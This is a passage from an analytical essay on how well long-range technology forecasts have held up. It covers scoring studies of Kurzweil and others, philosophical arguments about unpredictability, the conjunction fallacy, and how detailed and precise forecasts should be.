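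Heinlein also predicted that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb's published data listed this as correct, apparently because of autopilots and an Air Force command aircraft. The same reader pointed out that no central computer flies the planes. The data collector agreed and changed the grade to "ambiguous", but the reader considered the prediction a complete miss. The prediction had then received all three possible grades, although nobody disputed the facts about aviation.

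The grade for a Kurzweil prediction can depend on how the grader reads the word "and". In 1999 he predicted that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked the prediction wrong because only the book-sized computers had come true. Someone who read the list as a set of examples might reasonably give partial credit.

### Kurzweil's record

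Kurzweil bases his predictions on a "law of accelerating returns", by which technological progress speeds itself up. His supporters have claimed that 86 percent of his predictions came true. Luu checked a list that one of those supporters had cited and found that four of its 59 gradable predictions had come true. Those four were mostly cautious, such as the forecast that no global economic collapse would occur by 2019. The list was not a fair sample, since it left out both a correct prediction, that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and a wrong one, that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019.

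Two group assessments organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong were more favorable. Volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Karnofsky reports that the predictions for 2009 received about as many true or weakly true ratings as false or weakly false ones. For the 2019 predictions, false and weakly false ratings outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one, and 52 percent were rated false outright. Karnofsky called this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

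Luu objected that the second result counts votes instead of predictions, even though volunteers could skip any prediction they liked. When he averaged the votes on each prediction, only 3 of 105 came out as "true", whereas 12 percent of all votes were "true". His objection to the published figure is fair, but averaging also pulls disputed predictions toward the middle. When averaged this way, only 32 of the 105, or 30 percent, came out as flatly false. By either method, Kurzweil got far more wrong than right for 2019, and nothing close to 86 percent right. It is harder to say whether he was mistaken or merely early. The difference matters for forecasts about what will happen within a lifetime, because a prediction that comes true ten years late fails all of these tests, but someone who heard it at 30 will probably still be alive.

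### Do people date AI within their own lifetimes?

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no tendency for forecasters to predict human-level AI shortly before their own expected deaths. Skeptics had long suspected that forecasters place a great event just before they die, when it could still save them, an idea sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it with a collection of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. They compared each date with the year the forecaster would die, assuming a life of 80 years.

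"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) found that more than a third of forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing. If forecasts put it about 20 years away whatever year they are made, they cannot be tracking the technology very closely. Forecasters may favor that distance because it is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody will check it soon. Some of the early dates had already long passed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

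The collection is better evidence of how people choose dates than of how accurate those dates are, since most of the predicted years still lay ahead in 2012. Fear of death is a poor explanation for the dates, at least in this sample, which weakens one easy objection to forecasts of upheaval "in our lifetimes". But nearly anyone under 60 who predicts an arrival in 20 years, as forecasters often do, is predicting one within their own lifetime.

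### What executives expected by 2025

In 2015 the World Economic Forum published *Deep Shift*, a survey of more than 800 executives and experts from the information technology industry on when 21 "tipping points" would occur. Most respondents expected nearly all of them by 2025. The outcomes were mixed, as six of the items show.

| Tipping point | Share expecting it by 2025 | What had happened by the end of 2025 |
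|---|---|---|
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 87% | Arguably true before the survey: a San Francisco hospital system opened a robotic pharmacy in 2011 |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | No: about three-quarters were online |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | No: a few thousand robotaxis, in a country with nearly 300 million vehicles |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | No |
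| More trips worldwide by car sharing than in private cars | 67% | No |
| First AI machine on a company's board | 45% | Arguably true before the survey: a Hong Kong investment firm announced one in 2014 |

The percentages are shares of respondents, not the probabilities that individual respondents assigned to the event. Somebody who thought driverless cars had a 55 percent chance of reaching the threshold would count toward the 78 percent just as much as somebody who was certain. The survey therefore cannot yield a Brier score, but it can still show that a large majority of an industry was wrong about its own field ten years ahead.

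The driverless-car forecast was off by a factor of thousands. Driverless cars do carry paying passengers, so the respondents were right that the technology would work, but they badly overestimated how fast it would replace the cars people already owned. The forecast for internet access came much closer, and access may pass 90 percent within a decade or two of the survey's date. The questions about the pharmacist and the board member were poorly designed, because a hospital or a firm can apply either label when it likes, and the resolution criteria could not separate a real change from publicity.

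### What the scores leave out

All of these studies cover only forecasts that survived and could be checked. Mullins could establish the outcome for 57 percent of the assessable forecasts, and the 2012 study for about half. Nobody knows whether the rest did better or worse. Choosing famous forecasters can also bias the results, because they may be famous for having been right. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing novelists, but one of his readers suggested that science fiction becomes a classic partly because its predictions hold up, in which case Asimov and Clarke were also selected for foresight. Nearly all the scoring also ignores technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since failing to foresee a weapon can harm an army as much as expecting one that never arrives.

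Many forecasts have no date. Arb gave each undated prediction the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones, which is a reasonable guess but assigns the writer a date they never gave. Luu thought Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s had described the future of the internet with uncanny accuracy, but he could not score them because they gave no clear dates. Even dated forecasts can be impossible to settle. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

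Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so their calibration can't be tested. *The Year 2000* is unusual in giving even a rough figure, but Muehlhauser had to infer what it meant from a remark about betting odds.

The hardest problem in judging forecasting records is the lack of an agreed measure of how difficult each prediction was. Anyone can build a perfect record with safe predictions, such as that the world will still have cities in ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, according to Luu, largely by betting against people who expected something dramatic. This method will almost never predict an upheaval until one is already likely.

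Arb tried to adjust for difficulty by having its graders rate each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The graders had to guess, decades later, what had seemed obvious when each prediction was made, and they changed their minds. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated this prediction difficult, then lowered it to the middle of the scale over Karnofsky's objection. Only 11 of Clarke's clearly right or wrong predictions met Arb's strictest criteria, so moving one into or out of that group changes his score by several points.

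Comparing forecasts with chance would avoid such judgments. The Defense Department studies and Mullins both report that most methods beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, was not convinced by how it estimated chance. A random guess at a question with three possible answers is right a third of the time, but there is no comparable figure for whether humans would be hibernating by 2000. A 1967 poll of educated people on the same 100 innovations would be a better baseline, but nobody took one.

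## Why is the form of a new technology hard to foresee?

Forecasters can only predict an invention that somebody has already imagined, which rules out any device that depends on a concept nobody has thought of yet. Kahn and Wiener could list human hibernation in 1967 because the idea was familiar, although nobody knew how to achieve it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used this limit on forecasting to argue that nobody can predict the course of history.

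Popper was attacking "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict history from its laws or patterns. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, following Popper's own summary:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
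3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had a more formal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that proof concludes that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific means. McDonough illustrates the problem with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

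Alasdair MacIntyre applied the argument to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first speaker has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent".

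The word "radically" narrows this claim considerably. MacIntyre did not count Jules Verne's flying machines as an exception, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. Ballor makes a similar allowance for a speech in which Bill Gates predicted advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting, noting that much of this combined existing concepts. Many of the forecasts that researchers have scored also combined existing ideas, so MacIntyre's argument does not apply to them.

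MacIntyre's best example of a radically new idea is the theorem Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, which underlies much of modern computing. MacIntyre argues that nobody could have rationally predicted the proof or the later work that depended on it. But people wanted calculating machines long before Turing, and Charles Babbage had designed some a century earlier. Someone in 1900 could sensibly have predicted better calculating machines without any idea of Turing's theorem.

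### What the argument leaves open

MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could instead have predicted, more broadly, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. Log rollers, pack animals or the wheel would each have made this prediction true, and the speaker could have made it without describing any of them. The argument rules out foreseeing a radically new design, but not foreseeing that people will find some way to meet a need.

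People can have a fairly specific idea of a technology long before anyone knows how to build it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* notes that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. The essay mainly objects to Popper's logic. He defines future knowledge as what people will know later but do not know now. By that definition nobody has it now, but the definition cannot tell us how much of it there will be. Similarly, a professor cannot prove that an exam contains hard questions by remarking that students won't know the answers they don't know. The essay accepts, based on past experience, that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep changing history. That seems right, and it means that the chance of an unknown discovery upsetting a particular forecast has to be estimated from evidence.

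MacIntyre also tried to prove unpredictability from mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no general procedure can decide whether any given statement in a sufficiently rich system has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could predict which open statements mathematicians would prove within ten years. But the program he imagined had to identify only some of them, and Church's result does not rule that out. A forecaster who gives probabilities can also be useful without being right every time.

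Popper accepted conditional predictions about society ("if X happens, Y will follow") but not unconditional prophecies. He argued that astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. A broad technology forecast can be conditional. For example, if people keep wanting a machine that takes dictation, and somebody keeps paying for the research, engineers will eventually build one. A forecaster who drops those two conditions is also predicting demand and funding.

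The argument also doesn't rule out forecasts of the overall amount of invention. Ballor thinks we can expect radical innovations on statistical grounds without knowing what they will be. MacIntyre accepted that researchers can explain why some periods produce more discoveries than others, even though nobody can predict individual discoveries.

### Many devices for one job

The case for broad forecasts comes from early sociologists of technology. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) counts two Americans, William Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan, among the first academics to study innovation systematically. In the 1930s Gilfillan argued that quite different inventions can often serve the same function. He called these "equivalent inventions" and concluded that the function is easier to predict than the device.

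If five independent lines of research each have a 30 percent chance of producing a working dictation machine by a certain date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. But a forecaster who picked one line would have only a 30 percent chance of being right. Real lines of research are seldom independent. If all five need the same cheap electronic component and nobody can make it, they all fail. In the extreme case, where they always succeed or fail as a group, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 30 percent.

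In *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for a US congressional committee, Gilfillan (1964) named several fundamental inventions that he thought society was neglecting. He described many of them by what they would do, including a voice-operated typewriter, a machine that reads print, and a newspaper that arrives by radio and prints itself at home. Ordinary phones can now take dictation and read print, using methods he could not have described in 1964. People also receive the news at home electronically, as he hoped, but they read it on screens instead of printing it. These examples are only suggestive, because he listed wishes without dates, which nobody can score fairly.

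Gilfillan also complained that such inventions take too long to develop for patents to reward the people who start them, since a patent then lasted only 17 years. This slowness helps forecasters, who can often see crude early versions of a technology decades before it comes into wide use.

### Inventions with several inventors

Broad forecasts would be much less reliable if each invention depended on one exceptional person, who might never have been born. *The structure of invention* (2007) counts Ogburn and Gilfillan among the American writers who rejected this view in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If Darwin had died young, biologists would probably still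 have had the theory by about the same time.

The light bulb is a more extreme case. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly cites a history of Edison's work that names 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before him. Kelly admits that this does not prove the bulb was inevitable. A convincing proof would require rerunning history more than once and getting the same result each time.

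We also can't work out how common duplicate inventions are from a list of them, because the list leaves out inventions that only one person made. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes two estimates of the rate of reinvention. One is about 8 percent per decade. The other, based on lawsuits from 1998 to 2014 between rival claimants to a patent, is about 0.02 percent a year, or 0.2 percent per decade, which is one-fortieth of the first. Low rates like these might suggest that most inventions do depend on particular people.

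But both estimates probably understate how replaceable inventors are. Once an invention is public, others have little reason to invent it again, and few of the people who were already working on it end up in court. A count of duplicates also misses Gilfillan's equivalents, which are different devices that solve the same problem. The evidence that inventors are replaceable is good for problems that many people were already working on, such as electric lighting, but weaker for inventions that few people had thought of trying to make.

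### Confidence in the destination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much stronger claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Like Gilfillan's, his claim concerns capabilities rather than devices. But Gilfillan argued only that functions are easier to predict than designs, which could be true even if many functions are never fulfilled.

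The conjecture has no date, so by itself it cannot show what will happen in people's lifetimes. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because a missing capability may always arrive later. Bostrom was more guarded about a "posthuman" future. Fisher and Severini report that he made it conditional on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, being feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

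In 1983, according to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the first published claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict the technical process that would lead to it, and he called that process "not important".

A forecaster can consistently be surer of an outcome than of any one route to it, as the dictation example shows. The routes still matter, because the outcome cannot happen unless at least one of them works. They also affect the date, since one route might take ten years and another a hundred. Vinge gave fuller reasons in 1993. He expected technology to keep accelerating and intelligent machines to design still better ones, and he thought competition would drive people to build them first. Each of these reasons is itself a forecast, and the last is about human behavior.

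### Why uses and consequences are harder still

Even the inventor of a working device may not know what the public will want from it. Thomas Edison built the phonograph in 1877 and published a list of its likely uses the following year. He put dictation first and music further down, but music became its main use. Gilfillan wrote in 1964 that the US Army had developed the aerosol spray to rid its quarters of mosquitoes, and that people were now using it as a "boudoir spray". Manufacturers today sell aerosols mainly as household and personal products such as hair spray.

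The success of a product depends on the choices of buyers, competitors and regulators, and MacIntyre gives two general reasons why such choices are hard to predict. First, people cannot predict their own choices, and an outside observer who tries to predict them cannot foresee how his own later choices will affect theirs. Second, people react to what they expect others to do, and they often hide their intentions. A forecast can also change people's choices. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to avoid a revolution.

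Muehlhauser reached a similar view by reading many old predictions and histories of invention. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he judges that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible. Futurists judge feasibility far better, provided they respect known physics, but they often expect technologies too soon. Like everyone else, they show little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which working prototypes will become popular or profitable.

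He presented these as impressions and wished that someone would do a systematic survey. The scored studies partly support his view of feasibility, since forecasts did best when judges asked only whether a technology existed. But his method may overrate futurists. When nobody yet knows whether a technology is feasible, he checks whether informed opinion has been moving toward the futurists' view, though opinion can also move toward a mistake. He applied this test to human-level AI, where opinion had moved toward their view between 1955 and the time he wrote.

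Muehlhauser's readers argued over what should count as foresight. One thought it worse that futurists had missed home computers and the web. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story, "A Logic Named Joe". A third objected that pulp magazines printed so many stories that one of them will fit almost any invention. MacIntyre would have agreed, since he distinguished merely foretelling the future from predicting it on rational grounds, and a story that happens to match the future gave its first readers no particular reason to believe it.

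The same discussion includes airships as an example of a feasible technology that disappointed people. Inventors had proposed them since the late seventeenth century and flew one in the middle of the nineteenth. Many writers expected fleets of airships to capture cities and sink navies. Manufacturers eventually built them in quantity, but their frames were weak and they were hard to push through the wind, so they could not do what the writers had imagined.

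### Does this reasoning assume inevitability?

Fisher and Severini object to confident forecasts about AI because someone who starts from an outcome and works backward can easily treat it as inevitable. They argue that some forecasters write as if technology followed its own logic, when people decide what to build, buy and forbid. They also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. If enough powerful companies and governments believe that AGI is coming, each will race to get it first, and the race may be the main reason it arrives.

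People have given up many technologies that worked. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic faster than sound from the 1970s until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Engineers built nuclear-powered merchant ships, but few shipping companies wanted them. Macfarlane points out in *The importance of the wheel* that civilizations have sometimes given up even the wheel. Governments can also stop a technology by law. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but dozens of countries now forbid cloning to produce a human baby, and nobody has shown that they have produced one.

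Defenders of broad forecasts can reply that people often abandon a device because another one does the same job. Airships lost their passengers to airplanes, as one would expect from Gilfillan's argument. Bans can have the same result. Most early aerosols used chlorofluorocarbons as propellants. When governments phased out these gases because they damaged the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to other propellants and people went on buying spray cans. A broad forecast also doesn't have to treat its outcome as certain. Fisher and Severini mainly criticize people who do, and they distinguish them from those who, like Bostrom, call a transformation likely.

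This reply works for airships and aerosols but not for Concorde or human cloning. Nothing has replaced Concorde's three-and-a-half-hour Atlantic crossing. Even a very broad forecast can fail after engineers have solved the technical problem, so a forecaster also needs evidence that people will want a function enough to pay for it and that opponents will not be able to prevent it.

None of these cases refutes Bostrom's conjecture, because airlines might still bring back supersonic travel in 2080, or in 2280. But a delay can make a forecast about the lifetimes of people now living wrong. A fifty-year worldwide ban would be consistent with the conjecture, but the median person alive today would probably die before it ended.

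## Does leaving out detail make a forecast better?

Leaving out detail makes a forecast more likely to come true, but some ways of leaving it out make the forecast worse. People call a forecast "vague" when it counts many outcomes as success, when it doesn't define the outcome, or when it gives no clear probability. The table shows a detailed forecast about trucks, with invented numbers, changed in each of these ways.

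| Version | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Detailed | There is a 64 percent chance that battery-electric trucks will carry more than half of the European Union's road freight in 2050. |
| Broad event | There is an 80 percent chance that trucks burning no fossil fuel will carry more than half of the European Union's road freight in 2050. |
| Undefined event | There is a 64 percent chance that battery-electric trucks will have transformed European freight by 2050. |
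| Imprecise probability | Battery-electric trucks may well carry more than half of the European Union's road freight in 2050. |

Hydrogen trucks, or trucks that draw power from overhead wires, could make the broad version true, but a statistician could still check it against the freight figures for 2050. Those figures couldn't settle the undefined version, because if battery trucks carried 30 percent of freight, people would disagree about whether they had transformed the industry. Only the undefined version is vague in the strict sense. In the last version the event is clear, but readers can't tell whether "may well" means a 30 percent chance or an 80 percent chance. "Clean trucks could transform freight" combines all three omissions, so almost nothing could prove it wrong.

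### What each added detail costs

If events A and B both happen, then A happens, so the probability of both cannot exceed the probability of A alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this conjunction rule perhaps the simplest and most basic law of probability, and note that it holds whether or not the two events are independent.

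The size of the loss depends on how likely the second event is once the first has happened, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Suppose the truck forecaster keeps adding claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true if all the earlier ones are.

| Claim about 2050 | Chance, if the claims above are true | Chance that every claim so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks burning no fossil fuel carry more than half of road freight | 80% | 80% |
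| Battery-electric trucks alone carry more than half | 80% | 64% |
| Most of those trucks charge overnight at depots | 80% | 51% |
| Chinese companies made most of them | 80% | 41% |
| Most of them have no human driver | 80% | 33% |

The forecaster has good reason to believe each claim, but the whole story is twice as likely to be false as true. The number of details matters less than how much doubt each one adds. If five details each have a 99 percent chance of being true, there is still a 95 percent chance that all of them are. A forecaster can also lower the probability too much for added detail. If cheap batteries and long-range trucks nearly always arrive together, multiplying their separate probabilities counts the same doubt twice.

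A broad forecast that several routes could satisfy is more likely to come true than a forecast of any one route, as with the five lines of research on a dictation machine. Suppose each of five technologies has a 20 percent chance of causing a society-shaking change this century if all those before it fail to. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one causes such a change is about 67 percent.

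A shared obstacle, such as slow adoption of anything new, would lower that figure, because each failure would be evidence that the remaining technologies will fail too. If the first technology has a 20 percent chance of success, and the others have chances of 15, 10, 5 and 5 percent once those before them have failed, the figure falls to 45 percent.

### Why people find detail convincing

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended in the same year. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Under the conjunction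 rule, two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone, yet the average estimate for both was more than three times as high.

Students in Canada made the same error about disasters. One group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at an average of 2.2 percent. Another group put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. The earthquake supplied a cause, which made the flood seem easier to believe.

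A simpler question about heart attacks shows that much of the error comes from the causal link between the details. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a survey had picked a Mr. F. at random, and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. Of the students, 58 percent wrongly chose the second. When the second statement was instead about two unrelated men, with Mr. F. having had the heart attack and Mr. G. being over 55, the error rate fell to 29 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the two together.

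The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. No individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule, because each group saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have received a useful hint about how relations could collapse, which the others had failed to think of. If so, the lower estimate was the faulty one. But this can't explain the heart attack question, where students saw both statements side by side and most still chose the wrong one.

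Collins recounts a broader objection in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman did find wordings that reduced the error, but asking for percentages was not enough to eliminate it. When they asked students what percentage of the surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Forecasters also have fewer chances to use Gigerenzer's remedy, because they cannot count upheavals among a hundred futures the way they can count heart attacks among a hundred men.

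Tversky later helped develop a more general account called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Splitting A into A₁ and A₂, or "unpacking" it, usually raises its total support, even though the event is the same. One test asked people what percentage of couples had a given number of children, with a different group judging each number from 0 to 9. The groups' average answers added up to 199 percent.

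Unpacking a broad event into a list of specific ones can help forecasters notice possibilities they missed. Someone asked about "an upheaval from any technology" may think only of AI until they see a list that includes biotechnology and energy. But if they judge each item separately, they are likely to overestimate the probability of every one.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock saw the second problem when he asked political experts to work through detailed scenarios about the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158 percent afterward. The experts also became less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

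"Foxes" who specialized in the subject were the worst affected. Foxes draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. The foxes' willingness to consider new possibilities seems to have hurt them here, while the hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories and did better.

Checking that the probabilities add up to 100 percent would have caught part of this error. Dividing every Canadian probability by 1.58 restores that total and turns a 40 percent estimate into 25 percent. But whichever outcome the experts had imagined in most detail would keep its advantage over the others. The finding about accuracy is less certain, because it comes from two subjects on which nothing so dramatic happened. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise might have appeared to improve the experts' forecasts.

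### When nobody can tell what a forecast meant

These experiments support making forecasts less detailed, but not less clear. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the CIA's main estimates, found out in 1951 that readers had misunderstood one of its forecasts. The office had just reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

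Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds of an attack on Yugoslavia they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent. No attack came, so a forecast of 20 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 80 percent a score of 0.64. The same sentence could therefore have been a good forecast or a bad one, because it described the event clearly enough but left out the probability.

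The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found "serious possibility" just as troublesome. Only 49 percent of analysts and 55 percent of policy officers gave it a probability within 10 percentage points of their own group's most common answer. For "unlikely", which both groups most often took to mean 20 percent, about 80 percent of each group did. So some verbal probabilities are fairly safe to use, but forecasters of distant events rely heavily on "might", "could" and "possibly", and the survey found no consensus on what any of those mean.

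Loose wording also protects forecasters from criticism. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) observes that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and that forecasters often excuse a failed prediction by claiming that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. If the forecast has no deadline, they can use the second excuse even after giving a precise probability. An undefined event is therefore a more serious problem than an imprecise probability. Readers can ask the forecaster for a number, as the State Department did, but the number has no clear meaning if nobody has decided what would count as "transforming" freight.

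Kent's remedy was a scale of five phrases with numerical ranges. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. He had first tried eleven levels, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues objected to any fixed scale. Kent called them "poets" and himself one of the "mathematicians", but he conceded their strong point that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen shade of meaning. His finished scale left gaps. The phrase below "chances about even" covered 20 to 40 percent and the next one covered 2 to 12, so no phrase fit a 15 percent chance.

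### How precise should the probability be?

Kent's scale was a guess about how finely people can judge uncertainty. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. The 1,832 participants had given numerical probabilities for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers sorted these probabilities into a few categories, replaced each with its category's midpoint, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

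| Categories | Equivalent wording | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that…" | 31.4% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| 7, equal in width | An official scale of verbal probabilities | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 7, unequal in width | The official US scale of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' averages, but their median loss from using two categories was still 142 percent. The formula for the expected Brier score explains why the best forecasters lost the most. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability.

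With two categories, any forecast above 50 percent rounds to 75 percent. Someone who correctly gives an event a 98 percent chance expects a score of about 0.02, and rounding raises it to about 0.07, nearly four times as high. For a correct forecast of 64 percent, rounding raises the expected score only from 0.230 to 0.243. Rounding therefore does the most harm when a forecaster has good reason to be nearly certain.

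Leaving out detail can occasionally help forecasters who are nearly certain without good reason. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities to seven equal categories, the median score improved slightly, because some of those forecasters had been too confident. Rounding their less extreme probabilities made their scores worse. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about eleven categories, the number Kent had rejected as too many.

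Critics of numerical forecasts worry that they give a false impression of rigor. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from an intelligence textbook: what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, other than greater conviction? On the tournament's questions, the difference was usually real. But its forecasters looked an average of 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the result holds over several years. It may well not hold over fifty. Rounding to seven equal categories moves no number by more than about 7 points, so the penalty for rounding can never exceed about 0.005. Someone forecasting an upheaval by 2073 loses little by rounding 64 percent to "about 65", but would lose a great deal of meaning by writing "possible".

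### Being right and saying something

Leaving out detail makes a forecast more likely to be right but less informative, and a forecast that is sure to come true may tell the reader nothing new. For example, a technology is more likely to arrive "between 2030 and 2150" than "between 2040 and 2045", but the wider range is much less informative. Yaniv and Foster describe this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), and examined it in three studies in which people ranked estimates in order of preference. If audiences reward informative answers, forecasters have a motive to give more detail than they can support.

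Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied how people answer questions when they know too little to be both informative and confident of being right. People who know a fair amount can choose a level of detail that meets both aims, but for those who know little, any answer they trust is too coarse to be useful. Participants could choose how detailed to make their answers, yet they often gave ones they had little confidence in, especially when they knew least. They could avoid the conflict when they were allowed to answer "don't know". Long-range forecasters face the same conflict, and clients seldom pay them to say they don't know, though this research concerned answers from memory.

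The Brier score does not settle the trade-off, because it doesn't measure whether a question was worth asking. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 99 percent chance that trucks will still carry some freight in 2050 has an expected score of 0.0099. The 64 percent forecast about battery trucks has an expected score of 0.23, which is more than twenty times worse and only a little better than always saying 50 percent. Yet the battery truck forecast could help a company choose between charging stations and hydrogen pumps, while the freight forecast would not change anyone's plans.

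A better measure compares each forecast with what people already believed. Everyone already expects some trucks in 2050, so the 99 percent forecast improves nobody's score. If most of the industry had given battery trucks a 40 percent chance when the true chance was 64 percent, the specific forecast would have improved the industry's expected score from 0.29 to 0.23, even though 0.23 looks poor on its own.

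Broad forecasts can be informative too, when they suit the decision. A finance ministry that taxes diesel needs to know whether trucks will stop burning it, but the tax revenue will fall whatever replaces it. The ministry will therefore find the 80 percent forecast about trucks that burn no fossil fuel more useful than the 64 percent forecast about batteries. The equipment company needs the narrower forecast, because it could accept the broad one and still build the wrong stations.

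Someone deciding how much to save, or whether a country needs stronger unemployment insurance, may be able to act on a forecast of upheaval within a lifetime even if it names no technology. But a student choosing what to study at university probably can't, because an upheaval in energy would reward different skills from one in medicine.

### Hanson's defense of detailed scenarios

Robin Hanson, who fitted the growth modes to two million years of economic history, has also studied in great detail a possible future in which computers run working copies of human brains. Critics objected that ordinary AI was more likely. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* quotes his reply. He argued that perhaps a hundred times as many people were working on ordinary AI, but that it was probably not a hundred times as likely. The first researchers to study a neglected scenario can also make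 the easiest discoveries. He concluded that people should spread their attention across scenarios more evenly than the probabilities are spread.

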